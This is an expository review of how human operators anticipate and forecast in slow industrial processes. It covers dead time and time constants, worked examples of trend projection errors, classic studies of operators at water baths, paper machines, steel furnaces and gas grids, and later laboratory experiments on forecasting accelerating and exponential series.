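# Human anticipation and forecasting in supervisory process control, and what they mean for oversight of automation

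## What an operator has to foresee in a slow process

Process control is the work of keeping an industrial process, such as refining oil, melting steel or generating electricity, safe and productive. Automatic controllers now do most of this work from second to second. Operators watch them from a control room and step in when something goes wrong or when the plant has to change what it makes. Psychologists and engineers have studied these operators since the 1960s, and much of their research concerns anticipation, which means foreseeing a future state or event and preparing for it, with or without a numerical forecast.

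Operators need to anticipate because the processes are slow. A car turns as soon as the driver turns the wheel, but an operator who opens a steam valve may see no change for several minutes, and the full effect may take more than an hour. By the time a temperature is plainly too high, it may be too late for an easy correction, so the operator has to act on where the process is going as well as where it is.

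### A heated tank and its supervisor

In a simple heating process, cool liquid flows into a single tank, steam in a coil heats it, and warm liquid flows out. A valve sets the flow of steam. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the temperature, which is the process variable here. A process variable is any measured quantity of a process, such as a temperature, level or pressure. An automatic controller compares the measurement with the set point, the temperature it should maintain, say 60 °C. It opens the steam valve a little if the liquid is too cool and closes it a little if the liquid is too warm. An alarm sounds when the temperature passes an alarm limit, say 82 °C.

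The operator in charge of the tank usually sits in a control room away from it. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, describes these rooms as quiet and dim, often with three or four screens per operator showing plant diagrams, bar charts and trend displays, which are graphs of how a variable has changed over time. A real plant has hundreds of variables, and they affect one another. The operator chooses the set point, and the controller calculates how much heat that requires. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) lists the rest of the job as monitoring the process, managing alarms, diagnosing problems and carrying out the right control actions. Kluge also lists predicting the consequences of a disturbance once the operator has detected it.

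An ordinary alarm only compares the present value with a limit, so the operator still has to foresee where the process is heading. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives the example of a car's warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver cannot tell whether the system is sound or is leaking but has not yet reached the critical level. Similarly, an operator cannot tell from a silent temperature alarm whether the temperature is steady or moving toward the limit. Alarms may also come all at once. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant can change the state of 500 warning indicators in the first minute and more than 800 in the first two.

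The name for this kind of work is supervisory control: a person sets goals for automatic controllers, watches them and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explain the term by analogy with a supervisor of staff, who gives general directions, leaves the details to others and gets back a summary. They divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the experience. (Control engineers also use the term for something else. In the sense that *Supervisory control*, an engineering reference page, describes, the supervisor is a computer that adjusts the set points of simpler controllers.)

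Supervisory control came from space research. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, wanted people on Earth to command mechanical arms on the moon despite the delay as radio signals travelled there and back. An operator could cope with the delay by moving the arm a little, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up, but this was tedious. It was better to send the arm a small goal and let a computer on the spot handle the details. Sheridan's later review, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, adds that this arrangement helped even without a delay, because a local computer can react faster than a distant person when the arm is about to hit or drop something.

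Most of the delay in a process plant comes from the process itself, not from the communication link as it did on the moon. A computer on the moon avoided that link delay, but the tank's controller, though close to the valve, still has to wait for the liquid to warm up, and so does the operator supervising it.

### Dead time and time constant

Two numbers, dead time and the time constant, describe most of this waiting. Dead time is the delay between an action and its first visible effect. In the tank, warmed liquid must travel down the outlet pipe to reach the sensor. CBE30338's *Fitting First Order plus Time Delay to Step Response*, a set of university course notes, lists the usual causes as the transport of material, the time a chemical measurement takes, and sluggishness. The time constant is the time a simple process takes to complete about 63% of its response after the response begins.

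The figure of 63% comes from the simplest kind of process, in which the speed of change at any moment is the distance still to go divided by the time constant. The temperature therefore rises fast at first and then ever more slowly as it nears its final value, which in theory it never quite reaches. After one time constant it has covered a fraction 1 − 1/e of the distance (e is about 2.718), or about 63%, and after four it has covered 98%. In *Chemical and Energy Process Engineering*, Skogestad calculates a time constant of 20 minutes for a stirred tank that holds 1.2 cubic metres of liquid, with one kilogram flowing through every second. This is also the average time the liquid spends in the tank.

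With dead time included, the response to a sudden and lasting change in the input (a "step") is, in the form that APMonitor's *First Order Plus Dead Time (FOPDT)* derives for a process starting from rest:

y(t) = K·Δu·(1 − e^(−(t−θ)/τ)) for t ≥ θ

Here y(t) is the rise in temperature above its starting value, t minutes after the step. Δu is the size of the step, for instance how many percentage points further the valve has opened. K is the gain, the final rise in temperature for each unit of input. θ (theta) is the dead time, during which y is zero, and τ (tau) is the time constant.

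*Robust PI Control Design Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2010) notes that a model of this form misses some features of more complicated processes but approximately fits a large number of industrial plants. For small steps, K, θ and τ stay the same whatever the size of the step, so doubling the valve movement doubles the rise without changing its timing. An operator who has seen what one small change does therefore has a fair idea of what another will do.

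Suppose the operator switches the tank's controller to manual, so that the valve stays where a person puts it, and opens the valve by 10 percentage points. The gain is 2 °C per point, so the temperature will eventually rise by 20 °C, to 80 °C. The dead time is 5 minutes and the time constant is 20 minutes.

For the first five minutes the trend display shows a flat line. The most obvious way to forecast is trend projection, extending the recent direction of a variable. Here it gives a forecast of no change, although the temperature is already set to rise by 20 °C. At minute 10 the temperature has risen by 4.4 °C and is climbing at 0.78 °C a minute. Extending a straight line from there gives the values in the middle column below.

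| Minutes after the step | Straight line from minute 10 | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 °C | 4.4 °C |
| 20 | 12.2 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 30 | 20.0 °C | 14.3 °C |
| 50 | 35.6 °C | 17.9 °C |

The line passes the alarm limit, 22 °C above the starting temperature, shortly before minute 33, but the real temperature never reaches that limit. Within a few minutes, the same method has gone from missing the whole change to predicting an alarm that will not happen. An operator who believed the second forecast would close a valve that was set correctly.

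The line's value of 20.0 °C is badly wrong as a forecast for minute 30, but it is exactly where the temperature will eventually settle. This happens because a straight line along the initial slope of such a response reaches the final value after exactly one time constant, as Skogestad shows, and the same holds from any later point on the curve. An operator who can see the trend therefore needs one more fact about the process, its time constant, to calculate the final rise. With a time constant of 20 minutes, the final rise is the present rise plus 20 times the current rise per minute.

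### A deviation that feeds itself

The tank's temperature changes more slowly as it nears its new value, but in some processes the change speeds up. In a runaway reaction, heat makes the chemicals react faster, and the faster reaction gives off more heat. Skogestad's equations cover the simplest case of this, in which the time constant is negative and the variable grows without bound.

Suppose a reactor is 4 °C above its normal temperature, the deviation doubles every 5 minutes, and the safe limit is 40 °C above normal. The deviation will be 8 °C after 5 minutes, 16 °C after 10 and 32 °C after 15, and it will reach the limit after 16.6 minutes. At the start, the temperature is rising at about 0.55 °C a minute. An operator who projects that rate forward in a straight line would expect to reach the limit in 65 minutes, which is enough time to phone an engineer and discuss the problem.

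Checking again later helps less than one would hope. At minute 10, a new straight-line forecast gives 10.8 minutes to the limit, but the true figure is 6.6. The predicted time remaining has fallen by 54 minutes in 10 minutes and is still too long. If the emergency cooling has a dead time of 5 minutes, the operator must start it before minute 11.6, when the deviation is 20 °C and the reactor seems to be only halfway to the limit.

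Extending the trend in a straight line gives a prediction that is too high for the tank and too low for the reactor, so no fixed correction, such as always expecting a bit less than the trend implies, would work for both. The operator needs to know which kind of process this is, and the graph may not show it early on. People also make systematic errors when they extend a curve by eye, separate from those caused by assuming a straight line.

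In one of Skogestad's examples, two tanks are at 70 °C when the liquid flowing in becomes 10 °C warmer. An electric heater warms one tank with constant power. Condensing steam warms the other, and gives up less heat as the liquid gets hotter. Both temperatures start to rise at half a degree a minute, but the electric tank settles at 80 °C and the steam tank at 76.7 °C. In the first minutes, someone could tell the tanks apart only by knowing how each gets its heat, because the two temperature graphs look the same.

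That is the difference between trend projection and model-based prediction, which is forecasting from knowledge of how the process works, whether that knowledge is in an operator's head or in a computer's equations. Moses and Shamo draw a similar line between what an operator can read from the display at a given moment and "mental model" knowledge, the inferences the operator can make about the system. They add that such knowledge is always incomplete and may include false beliefs, and that people can follow only a short chain of inferences when time is tight. So predicting from a mental model is not automatically better than extending the trend on the screen. An operator with a wrong idea of the heated tank's time constant would also get the end state wrong. But during the dead time, when the trend is flat, only a model can forecast the rise.

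### Values, events, actions and controllers

So far, anticipation has meant predicting the future value of a variable, such as the temperature at minute 30, or the time at which it will cross a limit. This is the easiest kind of anticipation to test in a laboratory, because each prediction can be compared with a right answer, but it is probably not what operators spend most of their effort on.

Operators also have to foresee the next event, such as a pump starting, a batch finishing or a colder delivery of raw material reaching the tank. These events may not show on a trend display beforehand, and operators learn of them from schedules, telephone calls and knowledge of the plant. For *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, Bainbridge (1974) recorded people thinking aloud as they shared out electricity among simulated steel furnaces. The two main predictions these people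 kept in mind were the next event that would change power use significantly and the action to take when one was next needed.

To have an action ready, an operator must foresee how large its effect will be, when the effect will begin, and what else it will disturb. For the tank, the first two depend on K, θ and τ. The third is harder to foresee. Kluge describes how changing one input in a plant with many connected parts can set off several chains of cause and effect. For example, sending more steam to this tank may reduce the pressure available to the next one.

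The operator also has to foresee what the automatic controller will do. If the tank is back in automatic and the incoming liquid slowly gets colder, the controller opens the steam valve to compensate, and the temperature stays at 60 °C. An operator who projects the temperature trend will expect no change, and for hours that will be correct. But if the valve is 70% open and opening by 5 percentage points an hour, it will be fully open in six hours, and after that the temperature will fall. The valve's trend is the useful one, and operators will look at it only if they have some understanding of what the controller is doing. Controllers that hide developing faults in this way are a central worry in later research on automation.

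More capable controllers make this harder. Some now use a mathematical model to predict how the process will behave, and choose their control actions from those predictions. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* argues that these methods seem to lighten the operator's load but actually require the operator to understand more. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy wrote that the ability to predict would probably reside in both a computer's model and the operator's mental model. These two models will not necessarily agree.

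Much of the later research treats these abilities as part of situation awareness, a concept that the engineer Mica Endsley formalised. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting the system's state into the near future. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) applies these levels to nuclear control rooms. The concept is also used in design practice. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for particle-accelerator control rooms, makes supporting all three levels a basic goal for displays.

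In the runaway reactor, perception means noticing that the temperature is 4 °C high and rising. Comprehension means realising that the reaction is heating itself. Projection means knowing that about 17 minutes remain, not 65. An operator can read every instrument correctly and still fail at projection. Moses and Shamo propose that, at a minimum, an operator should always know enough to recognise when the system's current behaviour breaks its specifications. That standard is too low for a slow process, because at minute 12 the reactor is still well inside its temperature limit but it is already too late to start the cooling.

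## How operators controlled slow processes by hand: studies of the 1960s and 1970s

An operator who knows a tank's time constant can calculate from the trend where the temperature will settle. In the 1960s, when many plants still relied on people to turn the valves, psychologists began to study whether operators do anything similar in their heads. Much of the work came from people in Ted Crossman's group at Oxford, whose three research assistants, John Cooke, John Beishon and Lisanne Bainbridge, each went on to study slow processes. Umbers (1976), in *A Study of Cognitive Skills in Complex Systems*, reviewed their results and those of others, and added field studies of the engineers who run gas and electricity grids.

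### Heating water by hand

Crossman and Cooke's 1962 experiment used a very simple slow process. Subjects had to heat a beaker of water to a given temperature and keep it there. The water had a time constant of two minutes, a tenth of the heated tank's. Even so, as Attwood (1969) recounts in *The Interaction Between Human and Automatic Control*, people very easily made the temperature swing above and below the target, in a cycle of about ten minutes. Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, trace a long line of later research on operators back to this task.

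The temperature swings because the subject reacts to what the thermometer shows now. When the water is too cool, the subject turns up the heat, sees little change, and turns it up again. By the time the water reaches the target, the heat is far too high, so the temperature overshoots and the subject makes the same mistake in the other direction. Engineers call this way of working feedback control, or closed-loop control, and call the swings "hunting". In open-loop control, a person picks a setting from past experience, applies it and waits.

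Crossman and Cooke's subjects used both the bath's present temperature and its past behaviour, and an experienced subject could adjust the heat accurately without seeing the temperature. A similar experiment by Kragt and Landeweerd in 1974, with an air-mixing apparatus, shows more clearly how control changed with practice. Beginners followed the temperature closely and made it oscillate around the target. Later the same people closed the valve, waited, opened it fully, waited again and made one slight correction.

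In a study completed in 1965, Cooke asked subjects at the water bath to think aloud. All of them planned control changes in advance, and they made many more remarks about the future than about the past. Umbers describes several kinds of prediction in these remarks. In some, subjects only extended the recent trend. In others, they worked out what a change of setting would do, which change they would need later, or what would happen if they tried something. Cooke argued that these other kinds require an internal model of the bath, which later writers mostly call a mental model.

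Cooke also varied how often subjects could look at the temperature. Performance suffered only when the gap between looks exceeded one minute, which Umbers takes to mean that subjects were predicting the temperature in between. This is fairly weak evidence, because a process with a two-minute time constant completes about 39% of its remaining change in one minute, so even without predicting, a subject would never be relying on a reading that was very far out of date.

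Cooke's tests of subjects of limited intelligence were more revealing. These subjects understood what temperature they had to reach but could not learn to control the bath. They did not seem to realise that they had to find the one heat setting that would hold the water at the target, and instead kept making changes. The successful subjects had learned at least that each setting leads to its own final temperature.

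### A night on a paper machine

Attwood worked for a paper company and had seen the same swing on a much larger scale. Paper must have a specified basis weight, the weight of a given area of sheet. The operator, called the machineman, controlled it with the stuffgate, a valve that lets thick pulp into the machine. A valve change typically began to take effect after a dead time of about 3 minutes, then followed a time constant of about 20 minutes. The machineman usually learned the result only when a reel was full and someone weighed samples from it, roughly every half hour.

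On the night Attwood describes, the order called for a drop from 22.9 to 21.3 pounds (the mill's measure of basis weight) at 22:20. A new shift came on at 22:00, and at 22:05 the new machineman closed the stuffgate valve a long way. The reel at 22:20 weighed 22.6, so he closed it further. The reel at 22:50 weighed the required 21.3, and he left the valve alone. The next reel was light, at 20.2, so he opened the valve in two steps. The one after that was heavy, at 22.1, so he closed it again. This went on until four in the morning, and the valve ended up exactly where he had first put it.

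His first adjustment had been right, and he spent six hours getting back to it. The paper had been running 0.3 pounds heavy before the change. With a dead time of 3 minutes and a time constant of 20 minutes, about 45% of the drop should have appeared by 22:20, so a reel made with the correct setting would have read roughly 22.3 pounds. The actual reading of 22.6 was no reason to close the valve further. The on-target reading half an hour later misled him, because the weight was only passing through the target on its way down.

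When Attwood interviewed machinemen at three mills, all of them knew that a delay followed a valve change, but none understood its real nature. Each had a rough mental table of how far to move the valve for a given change in weight, and the tables differed considerably from person to person. They often took a sample 3 or 4 minutes after an adjustment, saw only part of the change they wanted, and made a second adjustment they later had to undo.

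Attwood's audience at a papermaking symposium disagreed about what the chart meant. Nobody had touched the valve during the three hours before the shift change, although the paper was slightly heavy throughout. One listener thought the night operator was just more inclined to make adjustments. Another argued that the evening operator had learned how unreliable his readings were, knew that changes would probably make matters worse, and so left the valve alone. If that is right, part of the skill of running a slow process is knowing when a deviation is not worth correcting, and researchers cannot distinguish this skill from inattention using only a record of control actions.

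Attwood built a laboratory version of the machine to study the problem under controlled conditions. An electric kettle heated running water, which then flowed down 18 feet of insulated pipe into a stirred vessel with a thermometer. The pipe added a dead time of a couple of minutes, whereas Crossman's bath had none. The time constant was about 10 minutes. Subjects had to raise the temperature, for example from 40 °C to 55 °C, by adjusting the power to the kettle.

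In the first version, subjects could see only the thermometer and could adjust the power whenever they liked. One subject, whom Attwood considered typical of the good ones, never got the temperature under control on the first trial and took 70 minutes to do so on the second. On the third, the overshoot was smaller, but the temperature still did not settle. A new group could adjust the power only once every five minutes, and most of them controlled the temperature even on their first trial, so being free to adjust it at any time had made people's control worse.

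In a third version, a chart recorder replaced the thermometer, so that subjects saw the trend. The first trial was a remarkable improvement over all the others. On the second, a good proportion of subjects moved the control straight to the correct setting and waited. Attwood suggests that they may simply have remembered the setting, since sessions lasted an hour and people who had the temperature under control in half an hour had another 30 minutes to see that their setting was right. He published charts of individual subjects but no group averages, so the size of any of these effects is hard to judge.

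### Sharing power among five furnaces

The operators of the water bath and the paper machine each had one quantity to control. In the steelworks that Bainbridge studied, the power controller had to keep track of five electric furnaces, each going through its own sequence of steelmaking stages over about five hours. Some stages used a great deal of power, some used between a sixth and a third as much, and some used none. Another operator ran the stages, while the power controller had to keep total consumption within a limit of 50 MW for each half-hour. Exceeding the limit brought severe financial penalties, and staying far below it reduced the amount of steel made.

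Foresight was useful because the limit applied to the half-hour as a whole. Suppose the furnaces draw 60 MW for the first 15 minutes, then one finishes melting and the total falls to 40 MW for the rest. Power use over the half-hour will exactly meet the limit, so the best thing to do is nothing. A controller who mistakes the early load for an emergency and cuts the power at minute 10 slows production for no reason. Controllers could also set each furnace only to 0, 50, 75 or 100% of the power its stage required, and at some stages a cut spoiled the steel.

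Experienced operators and university students did this job on a computer simulation. They made only 9 or 10 control actions an hour, far too few to show how they were deciding, so the researchers had them think aloud. Bainbridge divided the transcripts into phrases, grouped the phrases by subject, and wrote out the steps behind each group as a flow diagram, much like a small computer program. About a dozen of these programs covered most of what people said. These programs fitted into two larger routines, and the state of the power supply determined which one the operator was following.

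When power use was acceptable, the operator reviewed the furnaces:

1. For each furnace, note its present stage, a few details about it and the stage that comes next.
2. If the next stage will change power use significantly, predict the effect on the total.
3. If the total will then be unacceptable, choose an action to take when the change comes.

After finishing the review, the operator chatted to the experimenter while watching the power displays. Operators seemed to watch the displays continuously only at this stage. During the rest of the work, they could miss a significant change in power until they had finished their current line of thought, and then spoke as if noticing it for the first time.

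When power use was not acceptable, the operator looked for an action:

1. Check whether a furnace is about to change stage in a way that will cancel the error.
2. If so, consider whether that change will itself cause trouble, and what to do about it then.
3. If no such change is coming, choose a furnace to cut or increase, using rules of priority.

Operators checked the power again after each part of a routine and switched to the other routine if the situation had changed, so they did not follow these steps in a fixed order. They also looked at the most important facts about all the furnaces before going into detail on any of them, so that an operator who had to break off early still had a rough overview. Interruptions unrelated to the task did no harm. For example, an operator could say how many sugars he took in his tea and then go back to the exact point where he had stopped.

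The operators predicted the next important event from the review and the next best action from the search. They kept both predictions in memory, so when something happened they often did not have to think it through from the beginning. Bainbridge calls the remembered facts and predictions a "mental picture" of the process. The picture covers the furnaces' current state and what is about to happen, whereas a mental model is lasting knowledge of how the furnaces behave.

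Most of the errors she describes happened because the operator's picture of the process was out of date. When total power changed sharply, the operator chose an action before looking into the cause, if he looked into it at all, and so relied on an old prediction. In another example, an operator had correctly planned to cut the power when furnace A began to melt. Furnace B then stopped unexpectedly, which made the cut unnecessary, but the operator had not made a new prediction and cut the power anyway. An observer without the transcript would take this for a blunder and would not know that the plan had been sound when the operator made it.

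Operators also failed to carry facts from one routine to the other. An operator choosing an action might notice that a furnace had entered a new stage and use that fact, but still not update the picture built up during the last review. Beginners had this trouble more than experienced operators did. Some experienced operators remained poor at updating their predictions, and some could compare possible actions in ever finer detail but had difficulty committing to one.

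Beginners at first relied on feedback alone, correcting the power when it was wrong, and only slowly learned to take coming events into account. They reviewed the furnaces in alphabetical order, whereas experienced operators grouped those at the same stage. The most sophisticated operators calculated in kilowatt-hours what a future stage change would do. This account is the best description from this period of how prediction develops with experience. But according to Bainbridge, although the operators and the students thought differently, measures of how they controlled the power in this simulation showed little difference between them.

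### Looking an hour ahead, or a day

Beishon studied operators at work rather than on a simulator. In one paper mill, a change at the wet end of the machine appeared in the finished paper four minutes later and 50 yards away. He found that operators there made one large open-loop change, then small corrections by feedback. Some of their poor decisions were unrelated to foresight. For example, two operators read a division on one gauge as a whole unit, and a third read it as half a unit.

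In 1969 Beishon published a study of a man baking cakes in continuous ovens. From interviews and the man's thinking aloud, he identified eight routines, such as preparing an oven for currant cakes or correcting the heat after inspecting a batch. He concluded that the ovenman had tables in his memory giving the preferred baking time and temperatures for each kind of cake. The ovenman also kept a mental list of events and jobs for the next half hour to an hour, which he scanned and updated with a special routine. He often jumped from one routine to another before finishing the first, and sometimes could not give a clear reason for switching. Beishon's explanation was that people do such planning in anticipation of events, so nothing in the present situation accounts for it.

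Grid engineers have to look further ahead still. At West Midlands Gas, which Umbers studied from 1973, the simplest and cheapest policy was to take gas into the system at a constant rate and let storage absorb the hourly ups and downs in demand. At 06:00 the controller forecast the day's demand from the expected temperature and the records of earlier years, and then calculated

hourly input = (forecast demand + stock wanted at the end of the day − stock at the start) / 24

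Suppose the forecast demand for the day is 480 units, the store holds 124 and the controller wants to end with 100. The input should be 19 units an hour. If it is clear by noon that the evening will be cold and demand will reach 528, the controller needs another 48 units. For natural gas, a controller could change the rate by only 5% at a time, and the first change of the day required four hours' notice. A change ordered at noon would therefore add 0.95 units an hour from 16:00, or about 13 units by the next morning. Further changes were possible at two hours' notice, but a controller who waited until the stock looked low would have acted very late.

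Umbers first spent an afternoon shift with each of five gas controllers, noting what they did and asking what they were thinking, and later recorded controllers thinking aloud. He classed 88% of their goal-directed activity as predicting or deciding. The figure was only 32% for electricity grid engineers, so a job that looks similar may call for much less foresight. The gas controllers predicted in different ways, and some appeared more accurate than others, but their performance differed only slightly on a simulator of their own task.

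He also gave beginners a simplified version of the gas task, and gave some of them extra predictive information. They improved with practice, but the information made no difference. In a second experiment, beginners had twice as many trials and still could not learn to use the information effectively. Their remarks while thinking aloud were increasingly about the future, so they were trying to look ahead before they could benefit from it. These results suggest that designers cannot count on an on-screen forecast to make up for inexperience, although other kinds of computed predictions have helped operators a good deal.

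### A model of the process or a table of settings

Umbers concluded that the ability to anticipate distinguishes good controllers from bad, skilled controllers from unskilled, and people from automatic controllers. The evidence that it distinguishes skilled from unskilled controllers is good, since several research groups saw beginners start with feedback and move toward open-loop control. The evidence that it distinguishes good controllers from bad is thin. The gas controllers Umbers studied performed about equally well, and Spencer's earlier attempt to compare good and poor operators on a washing plant failed because differences appeared only under abnormal conditions, which he could not properly investigate.

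Umbers also first defines open-loop control as acting on past experience while ignoring current readings, but by the end of the survey he equates it with the ability to predict the future state of the process. These abilities are different, because someone who remembers that 175 volts gives 55 °C can turn the knob to 175 and wait without knowing what the temperature will be in ten minutes. Much of the skill in these studies could be this kind of remembering. The machinemen and the ovenman carried tables in their heads, and in Cooke's water bath study a scale on the control improved performance by letting people return to settings that had worked before.

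The best evidence that a table is not enough comes from a 1975 experiment by Brigham and Laios with a laboratory plant known as the "leaky cans". Some subjects could see inside the plant as well as its output, some received instructions about how it worked, some had a chart recorder, and some studied records of an automatic controller running it. People who could see inside did better, and those who also had the instructions did best. They even outperformed the automatic controller, though the controller had only the input and output to work with. Those who had studied the controller's records did almost as well while they kept to the path it had followed, but their performance deteriorated once they strayed from it. They had learned what to do in the situations they had seen, but had no satisfactory model for working out what to do in others.

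The chart recorder made almost no difference in this experiment, although it had transformed performance at Attwood's kettle, so neither result is a safe guide to trend displays in general. Explaining the process to people also had mixed effects. Crossman and Cooke's subjects did markedly worse after a scientific account of the water bath, and Kragt and Landeweerd's did no better after one. Attwood, however, reports that lectures based on his experiments helped papermakers avoid nights like the one he described. Umbers suggests that the subject of the lesson matters. The physics of heating water does little to help people decide when to turn the knob, but Attwood's papermakers learned how long the machine takes to respond, which they had been getting wrong.

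Nearly everything known from this period about what operators were thinking comes from what they said aloud, and from very few people. Bainbridge's main flow diagram describes one melting-shop manager. She found the rules for switching between routines by trial and error, fitting them to transcripts she already had, so the diagram closely matches those transcripts but has not been shown to fit new ones. What people said did agree with the state of the furnaces recorded in the computer log.

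Thinking aloud also leaves a good deal out. Bainbridge notes that people reported the size of a control change but rarely gave a reason for it, and that habitual decisions may never be put into words. Crossman and Cooke learned little from their subjects' reports except for signs that few of the control changes involved conscious decisions, yet Cooke later recorded many predictions with the same apparatus. People can describe a plan for the next ten minutes more easily than their feel for how far to turn a knob, so counting remarks about the future may exaggerate how much of the skill is prediction. Having to explain each step may also make a student think more carefully, as Gagné and Smith found in 1962 with people practising a problem-solving task.

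Bainbridge said that her study could not show whether operators run a model of the process in their heads. When a controller cut the power to a furnace, consumption fell at once and in proportion. With no dead time or time constant, the controller could predict the effect by arithmetic, without any sense of how a response unfolds. It was harder to know when the furnaces would change stage. For evidence of a mental model in a process that responds slowly, she referred readers to Cooke's water bath. She also cited a result by Andrew that, for simple control tasks at least, controlling with an explicit model and controlling without one may be mathematically equivalent. If so, no record of an operator's actions in such a task can show whether the operator used a model, and the difference will appear only when the process does something the operator has not met before.

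## How people forecast a changing quantity: experiments since the 1950s

When an operator turns a valve, it is hard to separate what the operator expected from what the operator did about it. Psychologists have avoided this problem by having people forecast without controlling anything. People watch a moving object and predict where it will be, or study a graph or a list of numbers and predict later values. The experimenter knows the right answer and can measure the error of every forecast exactly. These experiments leave out the further errors people make when they act on a slow process.

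### Objects that speed up

In 1954 the psychologist Gottsdanker had people track a pair of moving lines and continue the motion after the lines disappeared. If the lines had been speeding up, people kept a constant speed and fell behind. Davison Reynolds (2006), in *Modeling the Air Traffic Controller's Cognitive Projection Process*, reviews this experiment and many that followed it.

If an object accelerates steadily at rate a, a forecast based only on its present speed falls short by ½at² after time t, so looking twice as far ahead makes the error four times as large. In *Spatial Estimation of Accelerated Stimuli*, Bennett hid moving objects for 0.6 or 1 second and had people judge where they reappeared. At the highest acceleration, 8 degrees of visual angle per second squared, a forecast from speed alone is 1.4 degrees short after 0.6 seconds and 4 degrees short after 1 second. People's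 judgments still matched such a forecast better than one that allowed for acceleration.

Gottsdanker, Frick and Lockard later suggested that people infer acceleration by comparing earlier and later speeds, rather than sensing it directly. This comparison takes time, so a change of speed would be hardest to judge when it has just begun, which is when a warning is most useful.

People do take some account of the acceleration they see, though. Jagacinski and colleagues (1983) asked people to press a button when a hidden target should be passing a mark. The participants' timing best fitted an assumption that the target speeds up for a while and then coasts, so they seem to have expected the acceleration to stop.

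### Numbers that multiply

Acceleration should be easier to notice on a trend chart, where the bend in the curve stays on the screen, and easier still in a list of numbers, where anyone can compare one step with the next. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, gave such lists to 128 psychology students in Leiden. The instructions mentioned pollution, inflation and energy consumption. For each problem, the students had 20 seconds to estimate what value the process would reach if it continued unchecked for as many more years as the list covered.

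In the slowest-growing series, the numbers rose from 3 to 148, multiplying by e (about 2.7) each year. Some students saw three numbers covering this rise, while others saw five or seven. The typical answers below come from equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the students' responses.

| Numbers shown | Typical answer | Straight line through the last two numbers | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
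| 3, 20, 148 | 780 | 404 | 8,100 |
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 440 | 520 | 8,100 |
| 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148 | 320 | 580 | 8,100 |

The best group's answers were too low by a factor of 10, and the worst group's by a factor of 25. In the steepest series, which rose from 5 to 2,981, the correct answer was about 1.8 million, but students who saw five numbers typically answered about 10,000. Davison Reynolds writes that people forecast exponential growth by extending its latest speed in a straight line. Students who saw five or seven numbers did worse than a straight-line forecast would have.

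People made worse forecasts when they saw more numbers, contrary to Jones's 1977 theory that people fit the simplest polynomial curve that passes through all the points. More points require a polynomial with higher powers, which climbs faster, so under this theory the three groups would have answered 737, 2,625 and 4,035. Wagenaar and Timmers thought people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers instead. When seven numbers cover the same rise as three, the differences between them are smaller, so the growth looks gentler.

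Wagenaar and Timmers then checked whether students gave higher answers because they used more of the growth rate or because they were more willing to name a large number. Students in all three groups made almost no use of the growth rate. Those who saw three numbers gave higher answers because, as the researchers put it, they had a general feeling that the number was going to be large.

This suggests that faster sampling may not make a dangerous rise more obvious. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people extrapolated exponential growth less well from graphs than from tables, and rising curves less well than falling ones. Both results are relevant to control rooms, which often show a developing problem as a rising curve on a graph. However, students with 20 seconds and no knowledge of the process are poor substitutes for operators who know that a reaction can speed itself up.

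### Signals that wander, and when to look at them

Most process variables fluctuate up and down most of the time, and people forecast these rather better. Kobatake (1973), in *Characteristics of the Human Operator's Prediction Behavior and Its Adaptivity and Optimality*, displayed a random signal as a waveform and had people predict its future value. Participants relied mainly on the signal's rate of change, smoothed so that the fastest fluctuations had little effect. When the signal's characteristics changed, they adapted how they predicted to keep the system performing at its best.

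Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, added the decision of when to look again, which operators make all day. Their supervisor was penalized for each look at a randomly varying signal and for the squared difference between the signal and the prediction. The supervisor therefore had to weigh the penalty for looking more often against the error from relying on old predictions.

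Suppose a person loses 8 points for each look, plus a penalty whose rate starts at zero after each look and rises by 1 point a minute every minute. Someone who looks every T minutes then loses an average of 8/T + T/2 points a minute. The best interval is 4 minutes, with an average loss of 4 points a minute. Someone who looks every 2 minutes loses 5 points a minute.

Sheridan and Rouse found that people consistently departed from the best strategy in several ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose long prediction intervals even when these were best. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what kind of signal would have made each person's behaviour nearly ideal, and compared it with the real one. A person who looks too often may think the process is more erratic than it is, or dislike being wrong more than the scoring system assumes. This loses only a few points when there is a single signal,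 but an operator with hundreds of variables who checks one too often will neglect others.

Rouse followed this in 1973 with a slower task, in which people predicted only the next point in a series. Their predictions were far better than those from a straight line or simple curve through the latest points, but worse than those from a model with a perfect memory of the series. A model with a fading memory of old data and small random errors matched their predictions fairly well. So people can do more than extend the latest trend, at least when the signal keeps the same character and they predict only one step ahead.

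### Forecasts that change too little

Many experiments since the 1970s have found trend damping, the tendency to forecast less change than the recent trend implies. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Anchoring Model*, tested whether this tendency depends on how people see the data. They recruited 1,620 people from online survey panels and showed them the average monthly earnings of a company's employees over four years. Some saw earnings rise steadily from £3,000 by about £21 a month, others saw them fall from £4,000 at the same rate, and the rest saw them stay near £3,500.

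One group saw the whole graph at once. A second group clicked through it month by month, with earlier months staying on the screen, and a third also clicked through it but saw only the latest month. Everyone then made one forecast of the next month and one estimate of the average.

All three groups made forecasts that were too low for the rising series and too high for the falling one, but people who had seen the series month by month underestimated the steepness of the trend less. For the rising series, their forecasts were about £245 closer to the trend if earlier months stayed visible and about £143 closer if they did not.

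A difference of £245 is more than eleven months of growth, so people who saw the whole graph were forecasting, for next month, a figure that earnings had passed about a year before. An error this large is odd because the points strayed from a straight line by only about £3. People who earn £1 for the task may click carelessly, and random clicks near the middle of a scale would look like trend damping. The size of the error may therefore not apply to people who care about the answer.

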